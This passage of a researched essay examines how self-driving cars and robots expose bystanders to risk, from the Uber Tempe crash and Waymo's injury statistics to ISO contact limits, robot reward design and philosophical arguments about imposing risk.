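The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this. Its training course for operators used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered real ones.

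### One second without braking

The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the car did not warn her when the delay began. In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 metres during that second.

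Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the car would make violent manoeuvres to avoid something that wasn't there. Guarding against these was the design choice that most clearly made testing smoother while increasing the risk to pedestrians. Uber was probably not considering only comfort, since a car that brakes for no reason endangers the driver behind it. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended the Uber car.

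The trade can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, m the probability that the operator fails to react, h the harm that immediate braking would prevent, and f the cost of a false alarm. Braking at once is better when

p × m × h > (1 − p) × f

Suppose that h is 1,000 times f and that p is one in a hundred. If the operator misses one hazard in a thousand, the left side is 0.01f and the right side is 0.99f, so the car should wait. If she misses one in three, the left side rises to 3.3f and the car should brake. The operator in Tempe was looking down for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads.

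A second rule is harder to defend. When the pause ended, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. By then the software had spent a second checking the hazard, so the risk of a false detection was a much weaker reason not to brake hard. Like the yes-or-no cost in Safety Gym, the rule treated a collision at 39 miles per hour the same as one at 20, although the slower one would do a pedestrian much less harm.

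The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its original limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at a little over 30 miles per hour. With Uber's later limit of 20 metres per second cubed, it would have hit her at a little over 20 miles per hour.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing, assuming perfect sensors. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and decided which system should have priority, so the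 conflict could evidently be solved.

### The safety driver and the charges

Uber relied on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to respond in emergencies, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and back up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site.

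Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera faced the operator, but managers seldom checked the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to think that m was not small.

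Uber faced no criminal charge. Wamsley, in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, quotes a letter in which an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to Shepardson of Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported.

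The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. In the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built, an illegal crossing would also have reduced the weight given to her risk.

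Uber resumed testing in December 2018, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It had removed the one-second pause, and the new software allowed for jaywalkers and kept an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Pedestrians who met these cars later were safer, but Uber had learned what to change from a bystander's death.

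### The case for early deployment

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argue that waiting for nearly perfect cars would cost more lives than it saved. They modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. RAND sets out two of them:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
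| Time until the cars drive 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early case, the cars become about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, because they learn from driving. Early introduction saves more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in most of them it saves more in the near term too.

The cars are already slightly safer than the average driver when they go on sale, so total deaths should fall from the start. The argument therefore doesn't call for sacrificing people now to save others later. It also doesn't justify what happened in Tempe, because nobody had shown that Uber's software was safer than a human driver. But requiring a wait also harms bystanders, because human drivers kill pedestrians in the meantime.

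Kalra did not recommend the 10 per cent threshold outright. She thought that the right answer was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry. (Her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he worked for influenced the research.)

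The model also does not include a way to tell whether a car is 10 per cent safer. *Driving to Safety*, an earlier RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, found that test driving alone could not demonstrate this before release, since it might take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles.

### Koopman's objection to averages

The engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer William Widen accept that self-driving cars should reduce total harm, but say this is not enough. Their paper *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) quotes Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer vehicle occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, which would be a clear success under the model by Kalra and Groves. The European expert group whose recommendations Geisslinger followed would reject it, because the group holds that no category of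 road user should face more harm, even if the total falls.

If a company exposes road users to extra danger now so that its cars will be safer later, the people who bear the risk are largely different from those who benefit. Koopman and Widen call this transfer of risk ethically controversial and point out that the future benefit is uncertain and may need to be discounted.

They also worry that an average can hide a pattern in the remaining deaths. Pedestrian deaths might fall by 90 per cent, with every remaining one caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. People would reasonably object to those deaths because the company could have prevented them with a better design. A shared fault is also more dangerous in a fleet than in a human population, because when every car runs the same software, one defective update can cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdraws it.

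The average is hard to measure. Koopman and Widen put the American death rate at about one per 74 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 25 to 30 billion miles to show a 10 per cent improvement on that rate with the usual statistical confidence.

A defender of early deployment can reply that none of this is a reason to wait until the cars are perfect. Regulators could allow them on the road early, count injuries to each group separately, and intervene if any group did worse. Delay does not protect pedestrians if the cars would have hurt fewer of them than human drivers do. That seems right, but the case for early deployment then depends on having separate injury figures for each group, and on someone being willing to stop a fleet when those figures are bad.

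### Whom Waymo's cars have hurt

The largest body of such figures comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) covers its September update. Waymo reports that over 271 million miles without a human driver, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, with larger reductions for pedestrians and cyclists.

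Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in June, covering 220 million miles up to the end of March. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent below the human rate. Waymo's online data break them down by type:

| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 6 | 81 | −93% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 56 | −84% |
| Motorcyclists | 6 | 38 | −84% |
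| Another vehicle, front to rear | 73 | 139 | −48% |

On these numbers, Waymo has not made the roads safer for its passengers by making them more dangerous for pedestrians. The smallest improvement in the table is in rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The data do not separate injuries inside the Waymo from injuries in the other vehicle.

An independent study is less conclusive about people outside the car. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. But only one of Waymo's crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists.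 Its crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate for pedestrians (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 1.69) and 1.19 times for cyclists (0.38 to 3.69). For either group, Waymo might have been much safer than human drivers or more dangerous.

Waymo's own figures look better partly because it has driven far more since then, and partly because it compares itself with a higher human crash rate. Its benchmark assumes that human drivers would injure pedestrians in 0.37 crashes per million miles. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers had only 0.08 police-reported crashes with pedestrians per million miles. At the rates in that data, human drivers would have about 19 crashes with pedestrians and 11 with cyclists over Waymo's 220 million miles. Waymo's 6 and 9 would then be reductions of roughly 68 and 19 per cent, and the second could easily be due to chance.

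The lower benchmark is probably too low. It covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive and adds an estimate for injuries not reported to the police. The two sources also define crashes differently. Still, the improvement for pedestrians looks large under either benchmark, while the improvement for cyclists depends heavily on which one is used.

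### What the comparisons leave out

Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a fleet can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person would. They also note that Waymo's cars often travel without anyone inside, and the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes they kept in their analysis. This lowers the total injury rate, because there are fewer people to hurt, but it doesn't affect the figures for pedestrians.

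The comparison may omit people the car never touches. Teoh and colleagues counted a pedestrian as involved only if there was contact, and Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car hit nothing, because police data do not count such vehicles either. Injuries like those on the bus in Tallinn would be missing.

Totals are also a poor guide to safety in particular places. The NTSB recently opened an investigation after a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash doesn't establish a pattern, but repeated crashes in school zones could continue for some time without much effect on a 93 per cent reduction.

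The results apply only to Waymo, and judging the whole industry by them would leave out companies with worse records or no record. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for them. The study's data end in December 2024, before Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers. Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

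### What regulators ask to see

According to Koopman and Widen, the main criterion in Britain is that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. This suits bystanders better than a fixed limit, because a company has to keep taking reasonable precautions even when the risk is already low. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended in 2022 that the rules for self-driving cars should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard, which is more demanding than the average driver used in the American comparisons.

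The prevailing American criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and Koopman and Widen note that no federal regulator approves a vehicle before its release. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require a safety self-assessment from any company testing automated driving systems on public roads. NHTSA (2020) restated the request in its reply.

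American regulators do require crash reports. Since 2014, California has required one whenever a company's test car is in a crash that causes death, injury or any property damage. A national order from NHTSA has also required reports since 2021. The order's first two versions put every crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user in the same category as crashes with a death or an airbag deployment. In June 2025, the agency raised the threshold for reporting minor damage.

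These reports record harm to bystanders only after it has happened, and they do not give a crash rate, because no national rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with and without a human driver. Until it does, a company with a poor pedestrian safety record can keep outsiders from calculating its crash rate by not publishing its mileage.

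## How robots are trained and operated near people

Most robots that walk or roll among people are lighter and slower than cars, and much more of their trial and error can be done before they operate near anyone. Developers usually train a robot in simulation, move it to an enclosed area, limit its speed and force once people are nearby, and give a supervisor a stop button.

### From the simulator to the pavement

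An agent learning to walk in simulation can fall many thousands of times without hurting anyone or costing its owner money. In *GUARD*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) call trial-and-error mistakes "not tolerable" in work alongside people. The benchmark's own robots, which include a humanoid and a one-legged hopper, are all simulated.

An enclosure protects bystanders but not the robot inside it. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, describes a Chinese robot that damaged only itself when it ran into a wall while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out sparks.

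A supervisor with a stop button protects bystanders less than one might expect. The operator in Tempe had several seconds to react but did not react in time, and a robot's limb can hit someone before even an attentive supervisor can notice and press the button.

Delivery robots also keep learning after they start working on public pavements. According to Estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*, Starship's 2,700 robots together cross roads 100,000 times a day, and the company keeps training its models on a record of about 200 million crossings. At 100,000 crossings a day, a fault that injures someone on one crossing in a million would injure someone every ten days on average.

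### What a humanoid robot earns and loses points for

*Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small humanoid to walk and handle objects while a person steers it through a headset. The training reward has 16 terms, in which "base" means the robot's trunk and a negative weight marks a penalty.

| Terms and weights | What they encourage | Whom they protect |
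|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity 2.0; angular velocity 1.0 | Moving as commanded | Nobody; this is the task |
| Gait 0.75; foot clearance 1.0; foot slippage −2.0; foot orientation −5.0 | Regular steps on flat feet | The robot, from falling |
| Base motion −2.0; base orientation −5.0 | An upright, steady trunk | The robot, and anyone it might fall on |
| Action smoothness −0.15; action rate −0.125; joint velocity −0.002; joint acceleration −0.000025 | Gentle movements | Motors and gears, and slightly anyone a limb might hit |
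| Joint torque −0.002 | Low effort | Motors and battery |
| Joint deviation −0.125; joint position limit −10.0 | Joints well inside their range | The joints |
| Termination −10.0 | Keeping arms, body and head from touching anything | The robot, mainly from falling |

None of the reward terms refers to a person. Some protect people indirectly, since a robot that stays upright doesn't fall on anyone, but this protection can fail when the robot's task conflicts with a person's safety. Suppose the operator commands 1 metre per second and someone is standing in the way. If the robot stops, the velocity term drops from 2.0 to 2.0 × e⁻¹, or 0.74, a loss of 1.26 at every step. Pushing with an extra 10 newton-metres of torque adds a penalty of 0.02. Pushing would probably also tilt the robot and incur other penalties, but none for harming the person.

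*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026) includes a collision penalty in its reward function. The function adds points for following commands, spinning the wheels, swinging the feet and staying up, and subtracts points for bouncing, tilting, straying joints, effort and jerky control. It also subtracts 1 point for each contact above a force threshold of 1.0, regardless of what the robot hit or how hard, while spinning the wheels has a weight of 6.

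These papers use safety terms mostly to describe the robot. In *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026), "unsafe" describes positions of the robot's joints, and "catastrophic failure" means that the robot falls over. *CLOT* (2026) lists "unsafe collisions" among the physical constraints it enforces through penalties. Their penalty has a weight of −30, while the penalty for a run that ends early is 200.

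Leaving bystanders out of these rewards can reasonably be defended, because the rewards train a robot to balance and move its limbs, while a person or another program decides where it goes. The pavement robot that Nagahisa and colleagues trained chooses its own path, and its reward penalises hitting pedestrians. But the defence works only if something else in the finished robot protects people.

### Limits measured on the human body

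Industrial safety standards base a robot's limits on the person it might touch. An annex to ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification titled *Robots and robotic devices*, limits how hard a robot may press on each region of the body. If a robot clamps someone against a fixed object, the limit is 220 newtons on the thigh, 110 on the abdomen and 65 on the face. (A 10-kilogram weight presses down with about 100 newtons.) For a brief knock that leaves the person free to move away, the limits for the thigh and abdomen double, but the specification gives no permitted value for the face.

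Pressure, the force per unit of area, has separate limits. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, explains that pressure matters most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force matters most for broad or padded surfaces.

DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how the German accident insurers' research institute developed such limits. The institute searched published injury data, then mapped pain thresholds with the University of Mainz by pressing a small, angular plunger against people's bodies. Depending on the risk of a collision, the limit is either the point where pressure becomes painful or the point where injury begins, meaning swelling or a minor bruise. Some of the early limits for impacts relied on estimated factors. The institute and the Fraunhofer research organisation have since tested impacts directly, and the results will be used in the next revision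 of the standard.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body region as a mass on a spring. All the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring:

½μv² = F² / 2k, so v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and μ combines the mass of the person, m(H), with the moving mass of the robot, m(R):

μ = 1 / (1/m(H) + 1/m(R))

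For the abdomen, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. If the robot's moving mass is 10 kilograms, the reduced mass μ is 8 kilograms, and a force limit of 220 newtons allows a speed of up to 0.78 metres per second. A robot with twice the moving mass would have to slow to 0.60 metres per second. The calculation does not include how much the robot would gain by moving faster.

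Another method in the specification, speed and separation monitoring, is meant to prevent contact altogether. The robot must keep far enough away to stop before a person reaches it. Suppose it moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. In those 0.4 seconds the person covers 0.64 metres and the robot 0.25, so they need at least 0.89 metres between them, plus an allowance for sensor error. That is workable in a factory, but on a busy pavement the robot would hardly ever move.

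According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbs the content of ISO/TS 15066, including the contact limits. The limits are now in the standard's second part, which excludes applications "when the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). The definitions in the older specification, which Certifico reproduces, likewise describe contact between a robot and "an operator". The best-researched limits on robot contact therefore protect people who work with the robot, and the standard does not extend them to passers-by.

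Research has been slow to take up existing standards. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, far fewer dealt with standards, and the standards lagged behind the technology.

### When cutting the power makes a robot fall

An ordinary robot arm can lock its brakes when someone presses the stop button. A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so pressing its stop button may make it fall on someone nearby.

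Treating a falling robot as a rigid pole gives a rough estimate of its speed. When a pole of length L topples from upright, its tip hits the ground at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole 1.3 metres tall, about the height of the G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, that is about 6 metres per second, roughly eight times the speed permitted in the example above. A real robot would buckle at the knees and fall more slowly, and a designer can make it crouch before the power goes off. But crouching takes time and depends on the control system, which may be the part that has failed.

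ISO is developing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. According to the proposal, existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482, which covers robots outside industry, does not apply in factories. The new standard was a working draft in June 2025 and had become a committee draft by mid-2026. ISO had opened consultation on that draft, which still needs a wider vote and final approval. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

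The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but excludes those whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, so its publication would help a warehouse worker standing next to a humanoid but not a child at an amusement park. A second part, on how companies install and use these robots, will follow.

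### A kick in Xinjiang and a red light in Tallinn

In 2026, a G1 humanoid robot was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-western China, when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. In *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, Lim (2026) reports that the boy crouched in pain but apparently escaped serious injury. Another G1 had injured a child in March when it swung its arm while dancing at a festival. According to Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, engineers said the robot that kicked the boy was functioning "as intended".

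They may well be right. Performers program these routines in advance, so the robot was not exploring, and it probably kicked as accurately as usual. The fault lay in the arrangement that let a small child stand within its reach. Lim mentions no change to the show afterwards.

Lim puts the force of a G1 kick at about 100 newtons and cites experts who say that this could cause a young child severe pain and perhaps damage internal organs. Yet 100 newtons is below the limit for clamping an adult's abdomen and less than half the limit for a brief knock. The adult limits may be too high for a five-year-old, Lim's figure may be too low, or both. If the moving part of the leg had a mass of 3 kilograms and a speed of 3 metres per second, the specification's formula would give about 500 newtons. Nobody seems to have measured this kick.

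In Tallinn, a bus braked for a Starship robot and its passengers fell. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that the company kept its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Starship blamed bright advertising and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It also disputed that the robot had fled, saying its data showed the robot waiting for several minutes at a safe spot beside the road.

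Rerouting was quick, and it protects people at that junction even if the software has not improved. It does not protect people at other junctions with a bright advertisement behind the lights, and a fleet that crosses roads 100,000 times a day will encounter some of them.

### Why a limit outside the policy helps

Zhao and colleagues describe a way to enforce limits separately from the reward. The policy proposes an action, and a safety layer replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies every limit:

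minimise ½‖a − a(proposed)‖² subject to gᵢ(s) · a + cᵢ ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here cᵢ is the latest value of cost i, gᵢ(s) · a predicts how much action a will add to it, and dᵢ is the limit on that cost. If the only action is a speed and the only limit is 0.78 metres per second, a proposed speed of 1.5 becomes 0.78, and a proposed speed of 0.5 stays the same.

This formula does not include the reward, so the limit applies equally to a robot whose reward ignores people, one whose reward takes them into account, and one trying random actions in its first minute of training. A cost limit inside the learning problem usually restricts only an average, and the agent often has to exceed it before learning to stay within it.

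What the layer can guarantee depends on how it works. In the version Zhao and colleagues describe, the robot learns gᵢ from data, so the layer may misjudge situations unlike those in its training. A device that caps a motor's speed or force avoids this problem but is cruder. A cap low enough to be safe beside a child makes the robot slow everywhere, and a cap that applies only near people needs sensors that reliably detect them.

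Below the force limit, the robot's behavior still depends on its reward. If pushing people increases that reward, the robot may push everyone it encounters in the stomach with 109 newtons, and may do so repeatedly. Wilkins reports the allegation that the robot in Arizona rammed Trudy Perez again as she tried to get up. A force limit applies to each contact separately, so a robot also needs a rule that it must stop after touching someone and wait for a person to check.

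### What contact limits miss

Being knocked over can be much worse than being pushed. Suppose that a robot pushes steadily at chest height, 1 metre above the ground, on a person who weighs 60 kilograms and whose centre of mass is 10 centimetres in front of her heels. If she doesn't step back, she starts to topple when

F × 1 = 60 × 9.8 × 0.1, so F ≈ 59 newtons

The force limit for clamping a person's chest is 140 newtons, but a push below that limit can still cause a fall. Most people would step back in time, but someone with a walking frame might not, and could be injured by hitting the pavement. Limiting the robot's speed doesn't help much if the other person is moving fast, because even a stationary robot can bring down a bicycle. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) mentions a New Jersey man who plans to sue because a robot allegedly struck him while he was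 cycling.

A robot carrying hot soup can scald a child even if it bumps him gently enough to satisfy every force limit. ISO 10218-2 leaves out loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acid, and hot soup is an everyday version of the same problem. A lid that stays on in a collision would protect the child better than a lower force limit.

A robot can also injure people without touching them. The OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026) records robots that shattered glass shelters in Chicago and elsewhere. Nobody was hurt, but the falling glass could have cut someone nearby. In Tallinn, the robot never touched the passengers who fell, so it could have met every contact limit in the standard. Protecting them would have required a limit on when the robot could enter the road.

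## Moral arguments about imposing risk on people who have not agreed

Force limits and stop buttons reduce the harm that robots do to bystanders, but some risk always remains. Somebody has to decide whether a company may expose bystanders to that risk, and how much an injury to them should count compared with an injury to the company's own people.

Suppose the founder of a delivery company can test a robot's new way of steering in one of two places. In her warehouse, she would walk in front of the robot herself and have a 1 per cent chance of breaking her wrist. On the pavement, a stranger would have the same chance of the same injury. The robot would learn the same amount from either test. If the two expected harms count the same, the founder has no moral reason to prefer the warehouse.

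### The case for equal weight

The argument that they do count the same has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An injury is bad because of what it does to the person who suffers it.
2. A broken wrist does the same to a founder as to a stranger.
3. A chance of an injury is bad in proportion to its probability.
4. So the two tests are equally bad.

Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains that their standard method treats a 1 in 10 chance of killing someone as five times as bad as a 1 in 50 chance. The method also draws no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on someone else for the same gain. Utilitarians usually accept both implications.

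The main defence of the third premise is that chance differences average out over many cases. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of seat belts. If making them compulsory cuts the expected number of deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. The same reasoning applies to a fleet that crosses roads 100,000 times a day, but not to a single unusual decision, such as a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one.

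Hansson also objects on grounds of fairness. In his example, a repairman can stop a gas leak in a factory, but he has a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so weighing everyone's risk of death equally favours sending the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair and infringe his rights. He may be right, but the bystanders here are the neighbours, and sparing the repairman would kill about ten of them. Objecting to concentrating risk on one person therefore doesn't always favour bystanders.

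Equal weight would in any case be a big improvement for bystanders on rewards that leave their injuries out.

### The case for counting bystanders more

The argument for unequal weight starts from how each person came to be at risk:

1. Someone who freely takes a risk has less to complain about if she gets hurt.
2. Someone who gains from a risk has had something in return for it.
3. The owner chose the exploration and gains from what the robot learns, while the bystander did not choose it and may gain nothing.
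4. So the bystander has more to complain about, and her expected harm should count for more.

Hansson appeals to the same intuition when he writes that it matters morally whether someone risks his own life or another person's to earn himself a fortune.

Choice and benefit don't always go together. The operator of a test car chose the job and earns a wage for it, though she may have had few other offers. A pedestrian who will one day cross in front of safer cars benefits from the testing without having chosen the risk. An unpaid volunteer who walks in front of a robot has chosen the risk without benefiting. The pedestrian's claim to extra weight shrinks as the cars improve if it depends on how little she benefits, but not if it depends on her lack of choice.

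A defender of equal weight can reply that this shows only that the stranger has a stronger complaint, and that her broken wrist hurts no more than the founder's. That seems right, and both arguments could be sound, because one is about how bad an injury is and the other is about who may impose it. But a motion planner uses a single number for each injury, so its designer has to decide whether that number should reflect the complaint as well as the pain. With a weight of 3 for strangers, the founder should accept up to a 3 per cent chance of breaking her own wrist to spare a stranger a 1 per cent chance. The premises give no reason to choose 3 rather than 2 or 30. At any weight, a large enough gain to the owner will still justify hurting the stranger.

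### Hansson's test of a fair system

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) rejects risk analysts' practice of adding up everyone's risks and benefits without asking whether they fall on the same people. Economists, by contrast, usually refuse to let one person's gain outweigh another's loss. A poor person can lose under both approaches. Under the economists' standard, rich people can block a transfer of money to her by objecting, while under risk analysis the same people may expose her to danger if they gain enough by it.

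His alternative begins with a prima facie right not to be exposed to a risk of harm by other people, meaning that the right holds unless something overrides it. He then tries five candidates for the overriding condition.

| A company may expose a person to a risk only if | Hansson's difficulty with the rule |
|---|---|
| The benefits to everyone outweigh the risk | It can sacrifice her for somebody else's gain |
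| The benefit to her outweighs the risk | She could stop nearly all traffic, since strangers' driving does nothing for her |
| The benefit to her outweighs the risk, or she belongs to a group that shares the same risk and she gains from the arrangement | Drivers can accept one another's driving, but nobody can exchange one kind of risk for another |
| The risk is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and be barely better off than outside society |
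| That system is also equitable, so that she gets a fair share of the advantages | This is the rule he proposes |

The fourth and fifth rules allow indirect exchanges. Someone may be put at risk by a nearby factory whose product she never buys, but use a product from another factory that puts its own neighbours at risk. Similarly, a pedestrian who never orders a meal from a robot may still benefit from buses, ambulances and power stations that endanger other people.

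Hansson's rule requires a company to justify exposing a particular person to a risk, Ms Smith in his example, while the usual method requires it to justify the risk in general. Even when the company can justify exposing her, her right is overridden rather than cancelled, so the company may still owe her something if she gets hurt.

Hansson says the proposal is preliminary and needs specifying. The hardest part may be deciding which system counts. If it is the whole of modern technology, most people benefit overall, and almost any robot trial passes. The trial fails if the system is food delivery in one district, because a resident with a walking frame who cooks for herself bears the risk without benefiting. A company will prefer the broader definition. A sensible compromise might be to ask whether the people who carry most of the risk from robots also get a reasonable share of the benefits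 robots provide, but Hansson's rule doesn't require that comparison.

### If every small risk violates a right

A firmer defence of bystanders would hold that exposing them violates their rights, whatever anybody gains. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks how small a probability of a harm can be and still violate a person's rights. The danger for a believer in rights is an argument that philosophers call the problem of paralysis:

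1. If an action would violate someone's right by harming her, then any risk of that harm violates her right too.
2. Nobody may ever violate a right.
3. Almost everything people do carries some risk of seriously harming someone.
4. So almost everything people do is forbidden.

Stockholm University's summary of the debate traces the difficulty to two of Nozick's premises, that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. Holm (2016), *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, contains a reply to each premise. One denies that rights are absolute, and the other sets a threshold below which a risk violates no right.

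Nozick considers letting expected harm set the threshold at which imposing a risk violates a right, so that a slight chance of death counts like a larger chance of a bruise. But the tradition he belongs to holds that stealing even a penny violates a right, so it offers no smallest harm on which to base a threshold. If a penny did set the threshold, then at the American figure of $9.4 million for preventing a death, it would be about a one in 940 million chance of killing someone. Few companies could promise to keep the risk that low over a year of running robots on a pavement. Any higher threshold would have to come from outside the theory of rights, for instance from the usefulness of the activity, which would then decide how much risk is allowed.

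Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, reaches a similar conclusion through a story about a man who carelessly throws a log onto a highway. A woman who walks there every morning might trip over it. So might someone who is in Hong Kong that day, if he changed his plans and flew home. If every imposed risk infringes a claim, the man has infringed the claims of everybody who could possibly have got there. Limiting the principle to high risks doesn't help much, Thomson argues, because nobody can say how high is high, and because the log could cause a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so there is no single harm whose risk one could measure. (The last point is weaker against engineers, who can average over all three.)

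Thomson holds that people have a claim against being harmed but no general claim against being put at risk. Playing Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, when the chamber turns out to be empty, does him no harm and infringes no claim of his. It is still wrong, because the risk was high and nothing justified it. Causing harm infringes a claim even when nobody could have foreseen it, as when a man flips his light switch and, through a freak series of coincidences, burns his neighbour. On this view, a robot's near miss infringes no claim, but knocking a bystander down does, even if the company took every precaution. In *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, Zimmerman (2006) examines another of Thomson's cases, in which turning on a stove accidentally kills a neighbour. Thomson maintains both that turning on the stove was permissible and that the person who did so ought not to have caused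 the death.

A more recent proposal revises the idea of risk but not the idea of rights. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) distinguishes how probable a harm is from how abnormal things would have to be for it to happen. Making toast could burn down the house next door, but only if something went badly wrong. This distinction is awkward for a company whose robots explore, because when a robot tries a gap to find out whether it is wide enough, hitting someone is one of the normal outcomes, even if the probability is low.

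**Compensation.** Nozick sees three ways to treat a risky action: forbid it, allow it if the agent compensates those it actually harms, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone it puts at risk. If a company exposes a million people to a one in a million chance of death each, and a death is valued at $9.4 million, each person would be owed $9.40 for the risk. Paying everyone exposed would cost $9.4 million for certain, and paying only for actual deaths would cost the same on average. Nozick thinks paying everyone would be fairer but enormously cumbersome. If finding and paying each person cost $5, the company's total cost would rise by more than half.

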